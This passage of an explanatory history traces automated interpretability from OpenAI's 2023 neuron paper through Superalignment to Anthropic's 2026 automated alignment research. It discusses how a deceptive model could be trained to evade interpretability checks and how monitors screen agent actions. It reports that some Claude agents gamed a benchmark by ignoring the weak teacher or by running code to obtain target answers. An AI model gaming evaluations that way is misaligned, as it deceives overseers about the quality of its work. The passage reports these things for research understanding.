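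Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, did not think the problem was insurmountable, but he worried that ways around it would probably make interpretability fail in the same cases as other safety methods. Suppose tests of models' answers miss one dangerous model in ten, and inspections of their internal workings also miss one in ten. If the failures are independent, only one dangerous model in a hundred gets past both checks. If both checks rely on the same flawed assistant and always fail together, one in ten still gets through, so the inspection adds no protection. This is a serious difficulty for OpenAI's plan, which already used AI assistants to judge answers.

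Olah nevertheless saw a significant chance that automation would be very important, because AI was improving exponentially and interpretability might need to draw on the same progress to keep up. He still wanted to try for interpretability that people could do without automation, and admitted that his preference was partly aesthetic. He compared automated interpretability to the computer proof of the four colour theorem, which shows that four colours are enough for any map but which no person can follow in full. He hoped that the contents of large networks would be organised, for example into families such as neurons that each respond to a particular word in a particular language. People could then understand a family without studying every member.

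According to both notes, methods like OpenAI's would also still need a solution to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. This is another form of the LessWrong objection about neurons. Anthropic's team was trying to separate the concepts mathematically before explaining them, but was not yet persuaded that the results were the model's real units.

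As a compromise, Olah suggested "AI-assisted interpretability", in which AI speeds up the research and people verify the important parts. This is easier to trust than full automation but gives up much of the speed Leike wanted.

Most of the press coverage, the remark that the approach did not work and the doubts about neurons concerned the result, and a better method could address them. The LessWrong commenter who felt reassured was mostly judging OpenAI's intentions. The prediction about GPT-6, the fear of self-improvement and the question of trust concerned the plan, and no score on GPT-2 could settle them. Better explanations might even make the question of trust more pressing, since people would have less reason to check them.

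## Automated interpretability in the Superalignment programme and after

On 5 July 2023, eight weeks after the neuron paper came out, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, to be led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist. OpenAI aimed to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years, and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had already secured. The first goal was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, an AI system able to do most of what a human alignment researcher does. OpenAI would then run that system on a very large scale to align more capable ones. In a footnote, OpenAI added that solving the problem included convincing other machine-learning and safety researchers that it had done so.

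OpenAI's announcement divided the work of aligning the first automated researcher into three parts: developing a training method that would work on tasks people find hard to judge, validating the trained model, and running a stress test in which researchers would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether their methods caught them. The neuron work belonged to validation, which consisted of automated searches for bad behaviour and for "problematic internals". A copy of the announcement on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, shows that the words "automated interpretability" linked to OpenAI's page on the neuron paper.

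In May, OpenAI presented the paper mainly as an example of AI doing alignment research. In July, it also planned to use this line of work to check the AI that would do the research. This was a change of emphasis, since OpenAI had already mentioned audits in May as a distant aim. A research assistant is useful if some of its explanations are good and people can pick those out, but an audit has to find a dangerous mechanism wherever it is in the network, and people have to be able to trust it when it finds nothing. A method that explained about 0.3% of GPT-2's neurons well was a reasonable start on research assistance but almost no use for auditing. That summer, Leike told Wiblin that the neuron work gave "a glimpse of what future automated alignment research could be like", and in the same interview called interpretability a very good candidate for validation.

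### Keeping the test out of the training

Leike wanted developers to use training methods to make a system more aligned and a separate set of validation methods to measure how well the training had worked. He borrowed the rule from ordinary machine learning, where researchers keep some data out of training so that they can test the model on it.

If an interpretability tool found signs that a model was planning to deceive people, its developers could train the model until the signs disappeared, but Leike thought this would probably just make the tool useless. Such training rewards any change that removes the signs, including one that hides the plan. Suppose one model in ten is deceptive, and the tool flags nine out of ten deceptive models and no honest ones. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance of being deceptive, down from 10%. If training has taught every deceptive model to pass,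 the chance after a pass is still 10%.

A model's passing a check also means little unless people know the tool would have found a problem. The stress test was meant to show whether it would. Leike told Filan that researchers could train a model to pursue a harmless secret goal, such as running a Python command that does nothing, and then see how easily it got past their checks. OpenAI's neuron explanations were not ready to be used as such a check.

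### Leike's expectations of interpretability

Leike described interpretability to Filan as "neither necessary, nor sufficient". He thought there was a good chance of solving alignment by studying behaviour alone, and that even a complete understanding of a network would not tell him how to align a superintelligence. He still thought it would be crazy not to try, because researchers can read every activation in a network exactly and change any value. He thought nobody yet had a "slam dunk" result on a language model. He hoped for a new discovery about a reward model the size of GPT-4, since the reward model determines what RLHF encourages.

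He acknowledged weaknesses in his own team's paper. Neurons were "not quite the right thing to interpret", he said, because so many of them are polysemantic. The evidence for the "Canada" neuron was only correlational. To show that text about Canada causes the activation, he said, researchers would have to write new passages about Canada, write others about similar subjects, and edit a passage to see whether the neuron switched off. These tests would settle what activates the neuron but not how GPT-2 uses it, which Huang and colleagues soon tested separately.

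Leike valued the chance to combine detail with scale. A dangerous mechanism could be anywhere, so a method has to examine individual neurons closely and still cover the whole model. People can examine neurons closely but can't cover the whole model. He suggested that once people had worked out how to analyse one part, they could record the procedure and have an AI system repeat it everywhere, though he admitted that he was simplifying. When Filan asked how much of the problem was finding a better unit to explain and how much was scaling up, Leike answered that both were needed and that finding the unit might well be much harder. He told Wiblin that OpenAI could in theory have run the 2023 method on GPT-4 itself, but that it would have been very expensive and the explanations weren't good enough to justify it.

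Wiblin wondered whether a model might be especially good at explaining itself. Leike doubted it, and asked whether Wiblin could look at his own neurons and explain them. Li and colleagues later trained a copy of a model to explain the original, and their results favour Wiblin's guess.

### Transformer Debugger and the end of the team

The team's next public tool was *Transformer Debugger*, by Mossing, Bills and colleagues, announced in a post dated 12 March 2024. It helps users investigate what causes a small language model to behave as it does in a particular case, such as why it produced one word and not another. The software identifies the components that contributed to the choice, shows automatically generated explanations of what activates each one, and traces the connections between them. Users can also change a component's activity while the model runs and see the effect on the model's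 answer.

The demonstration of Transformer Debugger used a behaviour called indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Other researchers had already described the circuit behind this behaviour, so it was a sensible example for showing how the tool worked, but not a discovery. In the 2023 neuron paper, GPT-4 went through every neuron without anyone asking about a particular one. With Transformer Debugger, a person chose the question, formed the hypotheses and decided what to test, using the automated explanations as labels. This came closer to explaining a mechanism, but it examined only one behaviour at a time.

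Two months later OpenAI disbanded the team. Sutskever and Leike left in mid-May, and the company told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was moving them to other groups. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply with its other research and had begun to do so weeks earlier. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

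Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received anything close to the promised share. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told him this anonymously, and said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. One source said that nobody had defined the pledge, which could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. Leike had told Wiblin in 2023 that the computing power was for the problem and not necessarily for his team, so the team's budget is an imperfect measure of whether OpenAI kept its word. But Leike's complaint supports the sources' account of a shortage, and it contrasts with his confidence in 2023 that a good plan would easily win him more computing power.

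The shortage of computing power mattered particularly for automation. When Wiblin asked why the project needed so much, Leike's examples included running automated interpretability over the largest model and running a virtual alignment researcher. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Leike moved to Anthropic before the end of May. Fortune (2024) quoted his announcement that he would "continue the superalignment mission" with a team working on scalable oversight (another name for assisted evaluation), weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research. He did not list interpretability, for which Anthropic already had a team. By late August, Bills, Wu and Schulman had also left OpenAI, according to a separate report by Fortune (2024). Bills was the neuron paper's first listed author, and Leike, Wu and Schulman had written OpenAI's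 2022 plan about two years earlier.

### Features in place of neurons

In June 2024, after the team's end, OpenAI published its interpretability group's attempt to find a better unit than the neuron. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a second network to break GPT-4's activity into features, ideally one for each concept. Sutskever and Leike were among the nine authors. The second network, a sparse autoencoder, takes the list of activations *x* at one point in GPT-4 and works in two steps:

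*z* = TopK(*W*₁(*x* − *b*))

*x̂* = *W*₂*z* + *b*

The first step measures how strongly each feature is present, keeps the *k* largest values and sets the others to zero. If four features have the values 5, 0.2, 3 and 0.1 and *k* is 2, the result is 5, 0, 3 and 0. The second step approximates the original activations from the features that were kept. Training adjusts the matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂ and the offset *b* to minimise the squared difference between *x* and *x̂*. Because only a few features can be active at once, training favours features that each capture something that recurs in the text.

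The largest autoencoder had 16 million features and trained on 40 billion tokens. One feature responded to phrases about things, especially people, being flawed. Up to 90% of the features in a large autoencoder could stop activating during training, and Gao and colleagues reduced that share to 7%.

The result was still far from a full account of GPT-4. When the researchers replaced the model's real activations with the rebuilt ones, it predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Larger subject models also needed larger autoencoders to reach the same accuracy. OpenAI's company post *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) estimated that a full map of a leading model might need billions or even trillions of features. Many of the 16 million features had no clear pattern, and OpenAI, which had published an automatic method for scoring interpretations 13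 months earlier, acknowledged that it had no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid.

Gao and colleagues gave a further example of that score's bias towards broad explanations. One feature activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that predicted activity on every "stop" scored highly. The error gets worse as features become more specific, as they do in bigger autoencoders. Catching it requires simulating the feature on a lot of text where it should be inactive, which was extremely expensive with GPT-4 as the simulator.

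The group therefore tried, on GPT-2 small, a method that needed much less computation. It shortens a passage that activates a feature to the fewest final tokens that still activate it, then checks which of those tokens can be replaced by any other. The resulting explanation is a simple pattern of tokens, which can capture "don't stop" but not a concept that people express in many different words. For this test, at least, OpenAI chose explanations it could check over GPT-4's more fluent ones.

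Outside groups reduced the cost of language-model explanations. EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that explaining 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would have cost about $200,000 with earlier methods. Its own pipeline cost $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or $1,300 with Llama 3.1, a model anyone can download. At the Llama price, less than a tenth of a cent per feature, explaining all 16 million GPT-4 features would cost about $14,000, a billion features about $870,000, and a trillion about $870 million. Price was no longer the main obstacle unless the highest estimate of the number of features is right, although these figures exclude training the autoencoder and thoroughly checking the explanations. Transluce reduced the dependence on large models in another way, by training small ones.

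OpenAI later tried to make the network itself easier to explain. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes language models trained so that most of their connections are zero. The circuits in these models are often simple enough to draw in full on a whiteboard, down to individual neurons. Changing the subject model's activation function had already raised its scores in the neuron paper, which was a small precedent for this approach. But sparse models have to be trained from scratch at great expense, and the team thought it unlikely that anyone would ever train a leading model this way. Researchers can use the method to learn how small networks compute things, but not to audit a large model that already exists.

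### AI research in general by late 2026

Leike had given Filan a rough timetable. He wanted to know by mid-2025 which techniques could align an automated alignment researcher, and to have mostly finished building one by mid-2026 if models were capable enough by then. Models were not capable enough in 2023, but their capabilities have since grown very quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later.

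In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on AI's part in its own work, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and messages and sorted them into 378 types. Claude investigated how staff carried out each type, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. More than 90% of the work was at least collaborative, and none of it was fully autonomous.

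These figures cover all AI research and development, which is mostly the ordinary machine-learning work that Leike had expected the field to automate anyway, rather than alignment research. They also rest on a model's ratings of how much the same company's models contribute. Outside confirmation is limited. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually close access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR added that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too.

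The same measurements cover how people supervise work on this scale. One automated system checks agents' actions before they happen, and in August it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion actions. Another reviews completed work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50, or one in 2,000, reach a human reviewer. Leike's prediction that nobody would be able to look at everything has already come true, though AI is still far from doing 99% of the research.

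### Alignment research done by AI

The clearest test of Leike's narrower aim is Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), which took up weak-to-strong supervision, a problem the Superalignment team had worked on in 2023. A weak model teaches a stronger one, standing in for people who supervise a system smarter than themselves. Researchers measure success as the share of the performance gap recovered, (*s* − *w*)/(*c* − *w*), where *w* is the weak teacher's score, *c* is the best score the strong model could reach, and *s* is the strong model's score after the weak model has taught it. If the teacher scores 60, the ceiling is 80 and the student scores 75, the share is 0.75.

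Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, 800 hours in total, and recovered 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000. The copies proposed ideas, ran experiments, and shared results on a forum. Each had a different vague starting point, one of which was to use interpretability tools. Without these starting points, they all settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

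This is a large advance on what OpenAI got from GPT-4 in 2023. Leike's idea was to break research into small tasks and join them with a fixed recipe, and he was prepared to accept some loss of capability. That loss could be considerable, because the agents did much worse when Anthropic prescribed a sequence of steps than when they planned their own work.

The success carried over only partly. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on new mathematics tasks and 0.47 on coding, while the second-best made coding results worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement, though it tested only one idea and used a simple scoring method. Some agents also tried to cheat. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and had the strong model choose it, ignoring the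 teacher. Another ran pieces of code to get the answers it was supposed to predict. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries.

Anthropic had chosen a problem with a single numerical score, and said that most alignment problems are much less tidy. It concluded that its agents were not general-purpose alignment scientists, and that the bottleneck in alignment research could shift from generating ideas to evaluating them. The neuron paper had also relied on a numerical score, which made the task easier to automate but missed important errors.

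Anthropic also compared Claude's methods for correcting alignment failures with those of six experienced safety researchers working under the same rules. On average, Claude's methods closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, and the researchers' methods closed 20%. The researchers' figure came from the same benchmarks that their methods trained on. Under Leike's rule it counts as a training result, and only a test that the methods had never encountered could validate it. Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5 fix failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. This directly tested the step that OpenAI's plan relied on, in which one generation of AI helps to align the next.
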